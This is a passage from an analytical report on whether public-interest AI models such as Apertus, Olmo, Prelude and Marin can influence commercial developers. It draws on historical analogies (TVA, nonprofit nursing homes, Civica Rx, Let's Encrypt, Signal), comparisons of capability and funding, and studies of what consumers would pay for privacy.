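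The prices are consistent with either explanation, so the case for a threat effect rests partly on interpretation. Two studies of the TVA's wider effects don't settle the question, because neither shows how private utilities behaved. *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development* (Kitchens 2014) followed counties over time and found that the TVA did little for economic growth in the South. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti) compared the TVA with similar authorities that Congress never approved, and found that its gains in farm employment reversed when the subsidies ended but manufacturing employment kept growing. A comparison between neighbouring counties would also miss any benefit to customers of nearby private companies that matched the TVA's rates.

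### Nursing homes

Nursing homes are a harder test than electricity because families find it difficult to judge the care. They visit for a few hours a week, and the resident may be too ill to complain. The mix of nonprofit and for-profit homes in the United States varies from place to place, so economists can study whether for-profit homes provide better care where they have more nonprofit competitors.

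Most early research instead compared for-profit and nonprofit homes directly. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) argued that this method is flawed, because a for-profit home's quality may depend on its neighbours. Suppose, using made-up scores, that for-profit homes would score 60 for quality on their own, but competition from nearby nonprofits, which score 75, raises them to 70. The nonprofits have improved their competitors' quality by 10 points, but a researcher who compares the two groups finds a difference of only 5 and concludes that ownership hardly matters. The small price gap in Kitchens and Jaworski's electricity data might hide a similar effect.

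Grabowski and Hirth therefore looked at nonprofits' share of the market, which raised a problem of reverse causation. Nonprofits might do best where families already demand good care, which would make them look more influential than they are. They might also open where for-profit homes are especially bad, which would make them look less influential.

To deal with this, the study used instrumental variables. The method requires a factor that changes the nonprofit share but has no other connection with the quality of care. Researchers then check whether quality varies with the differences in nonprofit share that this factor explains. Grabowski and Hirth found that a larger nonprofit share improved quality in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole.

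This is the best evidence from these markets that a non-commercial rival can improve something other than price. Its weakness is that it assumes the outside factor affects quality only through the nonprofit share, and no statistical test can fully confirm that assumption.

Grabowski and Hirth say the results fit the idea that nonprofit status signals quality to families who know little about nursing homes. If those families choose nonprofits, a larger proportion of for-profit homes' customers can recognise poor care, so those homes can't get away with as much of it.

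That is the reverse of the earlier example, in which the people who cared most left for the public model and the company kept those who cared least. Whether a company behaves better or worse after losing customers depends on which ones it loses. But the nursing-home explanation depends on some customers being able to tell good care from bad, and few users of a language model can judge its developer's labour or data practices.

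Companies can influence nonprofits as well. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016) studied whether the dominance of for-profit nursing homes in a market affected which codes homes used to bill Medicare. They found that nonprofits were less likely to put patients in the highest-paying categories. The same question applies to public AI, since a small public developer in a market full of commercial ones might adopt some of their habits to keep up.

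### Generic medicines

Seven US hospital systems and three philanthropies founded Civica Rx, a nonprofit drug company, in 2018. Hospitals were running short of old, cheap injectable drugs, partly because these drugs earn so little that manufacturers have little incentive to invest in reliable factories. Civica tries to solve this with long contracts, in which its members promise to buy about half of what they expect to need of a drug for three to ten years. In return, Civica charges every member the same price and aims to hold six months' supply in reserve.

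Civica had much more secure funding than most charities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Nonprofit Drug Companies* (2025) that Civica started with $100 million in grants and loans from its founders. The Peterson Center on Healthcare, one of the foundations, says in *Addressing Shortages and High Prices of Life-Saving Medications* that it committed $15 million. By 2024 Civica had 59 member health systems with about 1,400 hospitals. It also had no quality gap to overcome, because its generics must meet the same regulatory requirements as anyone else's.

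#### Supply and price

Civica's members seem to have received a steadier supply than wholesalers provided. Between 2020 and 2022, Civica delivered 96% of the volume it had guaranteed, while wholesalers filled 86% of orders, according to a NEJM Catalyst study summarised in BioSpace's *Civica Rx's Unique Business Model Improves Drug Supply Security, Cuts Costs*. Wholesalers charged about 46% more for the same products.

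There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The University of Cambridge notes that one of the study's two authors worked for a hospital system that helped to found Civica. Government researchers also pointed out that the supply comparison used different sets of drugs on each side. GAO describes a study of a single buyer in which Civica supplied a larger share of the buyer's orders for 15 of 20 drugs, but warns that this may not hold for other buyers or drugs. One hospital system told GAO that Civica had reliably supplied the sedative lorazepam but had sometimes failed to deliver a common antibiotic combination.

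The broadest study of prices comes from researchers at the US health department. Parasrampuria, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of a Nonprofit Membership-Based Pharmaceutical Company on Volume of Generic Drugs*, used national sales data to compare Civica with 88 commercial companies that made the same 64 products. Between 2020 and 2022, Civica sold 350 million units for $256 million, or 1.7% of the market.

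Civica's drugs were not consistently cheaper than its competitors'. In the third quarter of 2021, Civica charged an average of $0.85 a unit and its competitors charged $0.58, but from the second quarter of 2022 both charged about $0.60. Prices for individual drugs varied much more, from 0.38 times the competitors' price at the 10th percentile to 2.15 times at the 90th. For drugs in shortage, Civica's average price had fallen to about half its competitors' by the end of 2022.

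A higher price need not mean Civica was failing. Two member hospital systems told GAO they would pay a little more for a reliable supply of drugs in shortage. They were willing to pay for a practice that most drug companies did not offer, although they benefited from it themselves.

#### Did other drug companies respond?

Competitors' average price fell from $0.90 a unit in early 2020 to about $0.60 in 2022, but the data don't justify crediting Civica. Competitors were already down to $0.58 when Civica was charging $0.85, and Civica had a very small share of the market. The product mix was also changing, and the pandemic was disrupting supply and demand.

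Parasrampuria and colleagues did not set out to test how competitors reacted. A test would have to compare the prices of drugs that Civica sells with those of similar drugs that it doesn't, before and after it entered. The test should sensibly begin with the drugs for which Civica has a large share of volume. That share ranged from 2% at the 10th percentile to 100% at the 90th, so Civica was very important in some markets even though the overall figure was 1.7%.

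There is also reason to expect a weak response from other manufacturers, because Civica sells its hospital injectables only to members. A hospital outside the group can't threaten to switch to Civica at short notice, so other manufacturers can go on serving non-members as before. Even members remain customers of commercial suppliers, since they buy up to half of what they need from Civica and can get the rest elsewhere.

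Civica's newer work reaches a wider market. California paid it $50 million to develop insulin under the state's own label, CalRx, in competition with Eli Lilly, Sanofi and Novo Nordisk. *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin, but California's Generic Label Off to a Slow Start* (Hart, 2026) reports that the state distributed more than 120,000 packs in the first seven months. Each pack cost $55, compared with $89 to $411 for the most popular brands before retail markups or discounts. This was still a tiny part of California's insulin supply, and a San Francisco pharmacist who stocked two boxes had not yet sold any. A good product at a low price evidently does not guarantee customers, let alone a response from competitors.

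According to Civica Rx's *New report* (2026), its affiliate CivicaScript, which sells cheaper generics through ordinary pharmacies, saved patients and insurers over $16 million in 2025. That figure covers savings from switching to CivicaScript's products, not from any change in other companies' prices.

Civica also had an unusual advantage in raising money. GAO found seven nonprofit drug companies in the United States, and six had difficulty getting enough funding. Only three had a drug on the market. Civica's founders included the hospitals that would buy its products, so it began with capital and customers. A public-interest AI developer could try to copy this by asking hospitals, schools or government departments to commit to several years of use before it trains a model.

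### Internet security

Unlike in the other cases, the nonprofit projects in web encryption and private messaging made technology that companies could use themselves, so companies did not have to lose customers before they changed. The evidence is a sequence of events with no comparison group, so it is weaker than the estimates for nursing homes.

To set up a trusted encrypted connection with a website, a browser needs the site's certificate, a small file that lets it confirm it has reached the right site. Most site owners used to buy certificates from companies and install them by hand. In December 2015 a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, opened Let's Encrypt, which gives certificates away. Software on the website's server can request and renew them automatically.

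Encrypted connections went from a minority of web traffic to the great majority within a few years. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easier to get, but Google also encouraged the switch. It began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled all unencrypted sites "Not secure". A site owner who switched that summer might have done so because certificates were free, because visitors would otherwise see a warning, or both.

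Most of the companies that adopted encryption were shops, newspapers and web hosts that needed certificates, not competitors of Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt changed their behaviour by making encryption almost free. Its competitors were commercial certificate sellers, some of which later adopted the same automatic system after it became a published internet standard. The sellers still charged for other services, such as checking a business's legal identity.

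Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the people in a conversation can read the messages. Its developers published the protocol, the rules phones follow to agree on secret keys. From 2014 they worked with WhatsApp, a far larger service owned by Facebook, to build the protocol into its app. In April 2016 WhatsApp announced that it had finished, and more than a billion people gained encrypted messaging.

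Losing users to Signal can't explain much of WhatsApp's decision to adopt its encryption, since Signal had very few users by comparison. WhatsApp had other reasons to encrypt messages. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance had made privacy a public issue in 2013, and Apple already encrypted its own messages. WhatsApp's founders also cared about privacy, and one of them, Brian Acton, gave $50 million in 2018 to set up a foundation for Signal after he had left the company. Signal contributed a tested design and people who knew how to install it.

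Customers did later leave WhatsApp in large numbers, after it announced new terms in January 2021 about sharing data with Facebook. Millions of people downloaded Signal and another competitor, Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the deadline for accepting the terms from February to May and explained them at length, but it did not withdraw them. Adopting a free component had changed the product for over a billion people, a larger effect than losing customers had.

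### Quality, visibility, copying and funding

The cases differ on four conditions that bear on whether a public AI model could change what companies do.

| Case | Quality compared with companies | Could buyers see the standard? | Cost to companies of copying | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA electricity | The same | Yes, on the bill | Lower prices, partly offset by higher sales | Federal money and sales of power |
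| Nonprofit nursing homes | Comparable service | Only partly | Better care, paid for every day | Payments for residents' care |
| Civica's hospital drugs | Same legal requirements | Price at once, reliability over time | Reserve stocks and long contracts | Founders' $100 million, then members' purchases |
| Let's Encrypt | The same for ordinary sites | Yes, once browsers showed warnings | Very low | Donations and corporate sponsors |
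| Signal protocol | WhatsApp used the same protocol | Hardly, except for experts | Free code plus engineers' time | Grants and donations |

Customers seem able to put pressure on companies only when a public alternative is close in quality, but Civica shows that this is not enough. Its drugs were as good as anyone's, and there is still no good evidence that competitors changed. A component can also be useful to companies when the organisation behind it has a much smaller product. WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption even though Signal had fewer users and features. Similarly, an AI company might take a data filter or a safety test from a public model that few of its own customers would want to use.

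The evidence on electricity prices is much clearer than the evidence on conduct because prices are more visible. Other organisations can also create visibility. Most people never thought about certificates until a browser warned them that a site was insecure. Google could show this warning because people already used Chrome, which could detect an unencrypted connection automatically, but no browser could detect what an annotator is paid.

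*The cost of copying* separates the software cases most sharply from the rest. Once the developers had written the code, other websites and apps had to do little more than install it. Responsible AI practices vary in this respect. A company can easily copy a published tool for removing opted-out web pages, although losing those pages may be a drawback. Higher wages and book licences are continuing expenses. Nursing homes are the only case here in which companies seem to have taken on a continuing expense to provide something better than they otherwise would have, and the people who benefited were their own customers.

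*Stable funding* matters because a company can wait for a weak competitor to disappear. The TVA survived years of lawsuits with federal support, and Civica's members had signed contracts. Let's Encrypt and Signal have depended more on donors, but companies can keep using a protocol they have already adopted even if the donations stop. A public model, however, loses its value as an alternative when its developer can no longer afford to train new versions, because commercial developers release new ones every few months.

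None of the five cases shows a company accepting a lasting cost to benefit outsiders because customers preferred a nonprofit. The closest precedent is WhatsApp's encryption, which also protected people who had never thought about encryption, but WhatsApp got the design for free.

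## Performance, use and funding of public-interest models

Customers can switch from a company's model to a public-interest one only if it does the work they need. They also have to expect its developer to keep improving it, since few organisations will rebuild their software around a model that may have no successor. By December 2026, public and nonprofit developers had released enough models to test both conditions.

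### Apertus after a year

The Swiss universities released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A model with more parameters can usually do more but costs more to run. Within weeks of its September 2025 launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it got the most basic questions wrong, according to Swissinfo's *One year on*.

Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, lists image and audio input, along with improvements in reasoning, instruction following and support for outside tools. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

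Apertus has found users who need a model that handles many languages or that they can run on their own machines. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for current models in general. The canton of Ticino decided to use it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and must keep them confidential. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus in its newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Artificialy, an AI firm in Ticino, often prefers it to other models for clients' translations.

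Apertus still falls short on other tasks. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the original and was more likely to indicate that it lacked information. It still trailed commercial models on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the sources support every part of an answer. One wrong answer, about Zurich's population, arose partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. Liip had not yet used Apertus in any client project. Artificialy, though enthusiastic about Apertus, found that it lagged behind other open-weight models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing flights and booking one.

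The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* describes Apertus as competitive with the top open models of its size. But according to Swissinfo, the team's own benchmark results put the original 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's judgement, but his firm likes the model and builds products with it.

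The developers of Apertus see it as a foundation for others to adapt. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, said that nobody designed it to rival ChatGPT. This is a reasonable aim for a public project, but it differs from that of the Brookings proposal.

### Why downloads do not count users

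Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, by its first anniversary. UC Today reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had reached 942 million downloads by February 2026 and Meta's Llama models 476 million. Those figures cover large families of models, so the comparison with Apertus is only rough.

The number of times a model is downloaded has no fixed relation to the number of people who use it. A student may download a model, try it for an afternoon and delete it. A company's automated tests may download the same files every night, adding hundreds of downloads a year but no users. Download counts can also understate use. The canton of Ticino needs only one copy of a model to serve all its offices. People who chat with Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service that hosts public models, download nothing, and neither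 do Swiss academics who use the version hosted at the national supercomputing centre.

Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions, including one from Singapore's SEA-LION project. These counts are a better measure of use than the four million figure, though the true totals are probably higher because anyone may deploy an open model without telling its makers. The counts do not show how many people each deployment serves or how many replaced a commercial product. Even if all 70 did, the lost revenue would be negligible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

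### The Allen Institute for AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. Its Olmo (formerly OLMo) models are the best-known fully open language models from the United States. Their history is the clearest test so far of whether private philanthropy can sustain a public-interest developer.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and updated it to Olmo 3.1 in December. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, promised the whole "model flow", meaning the finished weights plus the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training. In the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter base model scored above Apertus and Marin, another fully open model. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models at Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models had to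 be competitive to be viable. He thought reproducing what others had released 6 to 12 months earlier would not be enough.

Olmo 3 was cheap by industry standards. A summary of the *Olmo 3* technical report gives about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. That cost leaves out most of the work that comes before a successful run. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploration. If that share applied to Olmo 3, the computing bill would have been closer to $15 million, excluding salaries.

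#### The departures of 2026

In March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after two and a half years. By then Ai2 had released more than 300 models and other research products, with over 33 million downloads in total. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing. When asked why Farhadi could not do that at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He added that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace with those companies was the best use of donors' money.

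Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was also changing its approach. The $3.1 billion fund, created under instructions that Allen left, had previously given Ai2 an overall budget each year. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the fund was moving to grants for specific proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical applications over building open general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. Ai2's plans for 2026 were fully funded.

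Microsoft then hired Farhadi, the former chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led Olmo. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and said its mission had not changed. Lambert also left during 2026 but intended to keep working on open models.

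The Public AI Network had hoped for a "virtuous revolving door" between public institutions and companies. Microsoft gained people who know how to train a model in public view, and they may eventually persuade it to disclose more, though there is no evidence yet that they have. Ai2 lost much of the team that had made Olmo competitive, and it could do little to stop a company with far more computing power from recruiting them.

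#### What Ai2 has built since

Ai2 had substantial funding overall. In 2025 it won $152 million over five years to build open models for scientific research, with $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation. The first computing cluster from that grant began operating in May 2026. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said in an interview published by Ai2 (2026) that open models "remain fundamental". Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead its research and listed "scaled pretraining" among his plans.

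Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a language model. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. A developer that can no longer afford pretraining can adapt another developer's model instead, as SEA-LION mostly does. After so many departures, it was reasonable to wonder whether Ai2 would also turn to adapting other developers' models.

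On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a series of five small, fully open models that it pretrained from scratch on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, has 2.7 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as the larger Olmo 3, and took about a week to train on 128 GPUs. Ai2 made the series for researchers who want to study how models learn but have only modest equipment, and published 1,707 intermediate versions for them to examine. The models would be of little use to a hospital that wanted to replace OpenAI's.

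Ai2's news pages for the second half of 2026 list no larger successor to Olmo 3, though one seems to be on the way. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presented new training software that can handle models approaching or exceeding a trillion parameters, and called it one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". The post was about the software, and training a model of that size would also require a large amount of funding.

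Most of Ai2's other recent releases are smaller or more specialised. They include global satellite data, a simulated world for training robots, and an 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations. On 1 December, after Olmicro, it released a 4-billion-parameter research agent (Ai2, *Introducing DR Tulu 2*). Google is also giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 has done applied work like this for years, so these projects do not prove that its funder changed its direction. But an institute could stay busy, useful and solvent with such work while no longer offering an alternative to the large commercial models.

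### Two newer projects

#### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium that the European Union co-funds to build open models for European languages. On 2 December 2026 it released its first official model, Prelude 9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. According to the announcement, *Prelude 9B*, the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the data. The consortium reports that Prelude was consistently among the strongest open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks, and that in English it performed about as well as other fully open models of its size.

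Prelude cannot replace ChatGPT, however, because it is a base model. It has been through pretraining but not post-training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions. OpenEuroLLM warns against deploying Prelude as a chatbot without further training and safety measures, and plans to release a post-trained version within weeks. Prelude was also not quite fully open at release, because OpenEuroLLM had not yet published the data from the last phase of training, as GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) points out.

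The consortium has had substantial public support. Project slides from ÚFAL, a language-technology institute in Prague, put the total for OpenEuroLLM, its sister project LLMs4EU and their coordination at about €80 million, plus supercomputer time. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers, about seven times what Olmo 3 used, although some of the chips are slower. Even so, OpenEuroLLM (2026) said in March that it would need more.

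#### Marin

The best evidence against Hilf's view of what nonprofits can do comes from a much smaller team. Marin, an open development project at the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its experiments as they happen. Its staff grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the largest Apertus. It finished pretraining on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

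Training Marin was less expensive than it sounds because the model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 23 billion of 535 billion. Commercial developers use the same design. Marin shows that a nonprofit can pretrain a very large model with few staff, provided it has the computers. Hilf said that such work was very hard, which may still be true, and Marin had yet to turn the result into something ordinary customers could use.

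### How far behind are they?

Claims that open AI has nearly caught up with closed AI are usually about open-weight models built by companies, such as Qwen. The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

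How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test that involves reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla puts the overall performance gap at 3%. But Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on a computer.

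Epoch and Mozilla looked at the best open-weight models, which come from companies that keep their training data secret and can spend much more than a university. Their figures don't describe Apertus or Olmo. An official who read that open models were only 3% behind might mistake this for evidence that a public model would soon be able to compete with ChatGPT.

The most useful estimate of how far fully open public-interest models lag behind open-weight models comes from Marin, because it compares models of similar size. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model released in October 2026 after pretraining and post-training. By the team's own evaluation, Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size and about as good as GPT-OSS, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

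Snowball is probably further behind the frontier than the 13 to 19 months obtained by adding the two lags. Epoch's four months apply to the best open-weight models of any size, and many of those are much bigger than the ones Feuer used for comparison. Magnolfi's figure of two years for the first Apertus looks plausible by comparison, as does Lambert's earlier estimate of about 18 months. The Decoder reported Lambert's estimate when Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B in early 2025, though Lambert was then comparing open and closed models more generally.

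#### Where the gap opens

Public-interest developers do better at pretraining than at post-training. In Ai2's tests of base models, its largest Olmicro model averaged 56.5 across five groups of tasks, against 56.7 for Hugging Face's slightly larger SmolLM3, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The Decoder reported that OLMo 2 32B matched Google's Gemma 3 27B after pretraining, but that Gemma was stronger after both were fine-tuned.

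Feuer attributes this to a shortage of public resources for post-training. One important post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It needs large collections of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and very few good collections are publicly available. The open software for reinforcement learning is also less mature than what the leading companies use. Some newer companies solve the problem by buying private datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams. A fully open developer can hardly buy such datasets, because it would not be allowed to publish them.

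Post-training matters for competition with companies because customers buy the finished product. It supplies much of a model's ability to use tools and work through long tasks, which is where Artificialy found Apertus weakest. A government that wants a competitive national model might gain more by paying for shared post-training data than for a larger supercomputer.

A gap measured in months also matters less for some jobs than for others. Once a public model can translate a residence permit well enough, a better commercial model adds hardly anything. In programming, customers hand over harder work as models improve, so a two-year-old level of skill is a serious handicap. Public-interest models can therefore put some pressure on companies in translation and similar services long before they are competitive in general, though they may not attract those companies' most profitable customers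 at all.

### How the money compares

Current AI, the nonprofit that began at the Paris summit, has $400 million in commitments, more than any of these developers. France provided €100 million of its initial funding. It has spent modestly so far. Its first grants totalled $3.2 million and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The grants fund work such as datasets for more than 50 African languages and tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory. Current AI also launched Alpha Chat, a chatbot that ten organisations built on Apertus in seven weeks.

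Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, replied that "scale is not always the measure" when asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference. She may well be right about preserving languages, but her point is less likely to hold for competing with commercial developers, which spend far more.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which drew on a securities filing. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion, or $191 million a day. At that rate, this is how long Anthropic would take to spend some of the sums above:

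| Public-interest spending | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of the Olmo 3 training run | $2.75 million | 21 minutes |
| Current AI's first grants | $3.2 million | 24 minutes |
| Ai2's five-year grant from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $152 million | 19 hours |
| All commitments to Current AI | $400 million | Just over 2 days |

The comparison exaggerates the difference in some respects. Anthropic's costs include serving its paying customers and selling to new ones, which a research institute does not have to do. Universities may also use public supercomputers without paying a commercial price. But Anthropic also had $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and no plausible adjustment would bring Ai2 or the Swiss universities close to that.

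A lag of one or two years is surprisingly short given this difference in spending. Public developers benefit from methods that others have already published, and any given level of performance gets cheaper with time. Carey reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. A public developer can follow at a distance for a small fraction of what it costs to lead, but it still has to train new models regularly to keep the distance from growing. Ai2's main funder reportedly wants to move away from that kind of spending. Switzerland faces a milder version of the same choice. Apertus already takes a significant share of the country's public computing resources for AI, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that not everyone agrees with how those resources are allocated.

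### Can a weaker model still have influence?

The best-known reply to these points is Lambert's *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects when he left the institute. *Farewell Ai2* tries to explain why Olmo was influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even among models of its own size. Lambert regards the best of Ai2's work as research infrastructure. Because Ai2 published complete recipes, other researchers could change one step of the training and see what happened, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT. Many graduate students at one leading university told him they were building on Olmo.

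Some companies also use Olmo. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Google rebuilt the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch to check that Google's own training software and chips gave the right results. They chose Olmo because it was a strong modern model for which Ai2 had published everything they needed, including the logs. Its distance from the frontier did not matter because they wanted a reliable reference, not a model to sell. According to Ai2's news pages, a Danish project has also adapted one of Ai2's methods so that institutions can contribute to a shared model without handing over sensitive data.

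This is good evidence that public models can have influence through the spread of their tools and methods, and it makes the capability gap much less damaging to public AI as a whole. The gap still weakens the argument that public models can set standards through competition, and Lambert was not arguing that Olmo would take customers from anyone. Google took what was useful from Olmo without having to disclose anything more about Gemini's training data, and a graduate student who studies Olmo may well pay for Claude.

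He also acknowledges a limit to his reply. He thinks that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further. Researchers can learn a lot about how training works in general from an older or smaller model, but they learn less about long-running agents if the model can barely act as one.

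## Whether buyers reward responsible practice

Even where a public-interest model is good enough, as Apertus seems to be for translation, companies will feel pressure to act ethically only if enough customers know how each developer behaves and care enough to switch.

### What people say and what they would pay

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 59% said they distrusted AI companies and 71% expected AI to make their personal data less secure (The Next Web, 2026). Yet 49% used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024.

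Someone who distrusts all AI companies equally has no reason to switch from one to another. That person might prefer a public model, but 67% of the respondents also distrusted the government to regulate AI. Respondents might feel differently about a university's model.

Zou (2026) estimated the dollar value users place on privacy in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans and could decline both. The plans differed at random in price, whether people might review conversations, whether the provider trained its model on them, and whether answers included sponsored content.

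Users would pay an estimated $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimates rose to $15.24 for avoiding human review and $4.35 for keeping conversations out of training. Privacy counts as responsible practice here because customers can't check whether a company keeps its privacy promises.

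People may not actually pay this much. *What is Generative AI Worth?* used choice experiments to measure how much money Americans would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The median in March 2026 was $11.40, hardly more than Zou's estimate for a single privacy feature. The methods differ, and some people valued chatbots so highly that the mean was $124.50, but the comparison suggests that Zou's figures are better for ranking the features than for predicting sales.

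The past behavior of Zou's respondents supports the same conclusion. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used 0.34 more protective tools on average, such as temporary chats, after Zou controlled for concern, age and education. Each additional point on a five-point scale of concern was associated with only 0.17 more tools. These are correlations, but they suggest that lack of knowledge keeps people from protecting their privacy at least as much as lack of concern does.

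#### An experiment with real money

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) paid 610 people according to their choices. Participants could earn 15 extra coins by letting an AI system personalise a basket of products, but their data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would cost them 30 coins. A control group faced a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak.

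Participants were less likely to use the AI when the risk of a leak was uncertain. When they knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used it, whether the loss was a leak or a surcharge. Other participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Of these, 56% used the AI when they faced a surcharge, 42% when they faced a leak of their preferences, and 34% when they faced a leak of their age, gender and income.

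Participants then bid for a label that would reliably identify safe AI systems in a second round. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 for those who hadn't. The users' average bid was more than the label could earn them, which was at most 15 coins because above that price it was cheaper to shop without the AI.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to certify responsible practice, but 17.7 coins were worth only about 35 cents. Erlei and colleagues also point out that their label was perfect and that the losses were immediate and easy to calculate. A certificate for an AI company's data practices would be less reliable, and any harm it prevented might be years away.

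#### Paying for other people's benefit

In both experiments, participants were protecting themselves. The standard-setting claim also depends on buyers paying to protect authors, annotators or the public, and the evidence that they will is much weaker. *Consumers are willing to pay a price* (2022) found in a choice experiment that people would pay more for AI that could explain itself, which helps the buyer, but not for AI that was better for the environment, which mostly helps others.

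Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports a similar order of priorities among consumers in Japan, who ranked transparency above performance, and performance above sustainability. Cost was also critical, according to Asia Research News. Buyers gain nothing when annotators' wages improve, just as they gain nothing when emissions do. People might care more about an underpaid worker they had read about than about a tonne of carbon dioxide, but none of these experiments tested this or offered a choice between lawful and pirated training data.

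Price may also outweigh a developer's reputation for care. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta showed 1,989 Americans hypothetical chatbots with different features. Interest depended most on what the chatbot was for, and it rose sharply when the chatbot was free. Privacy also affected demand. A government could easily offer a free model and might attract many users that way, but users who came for the price would not be rewarding responsible development.

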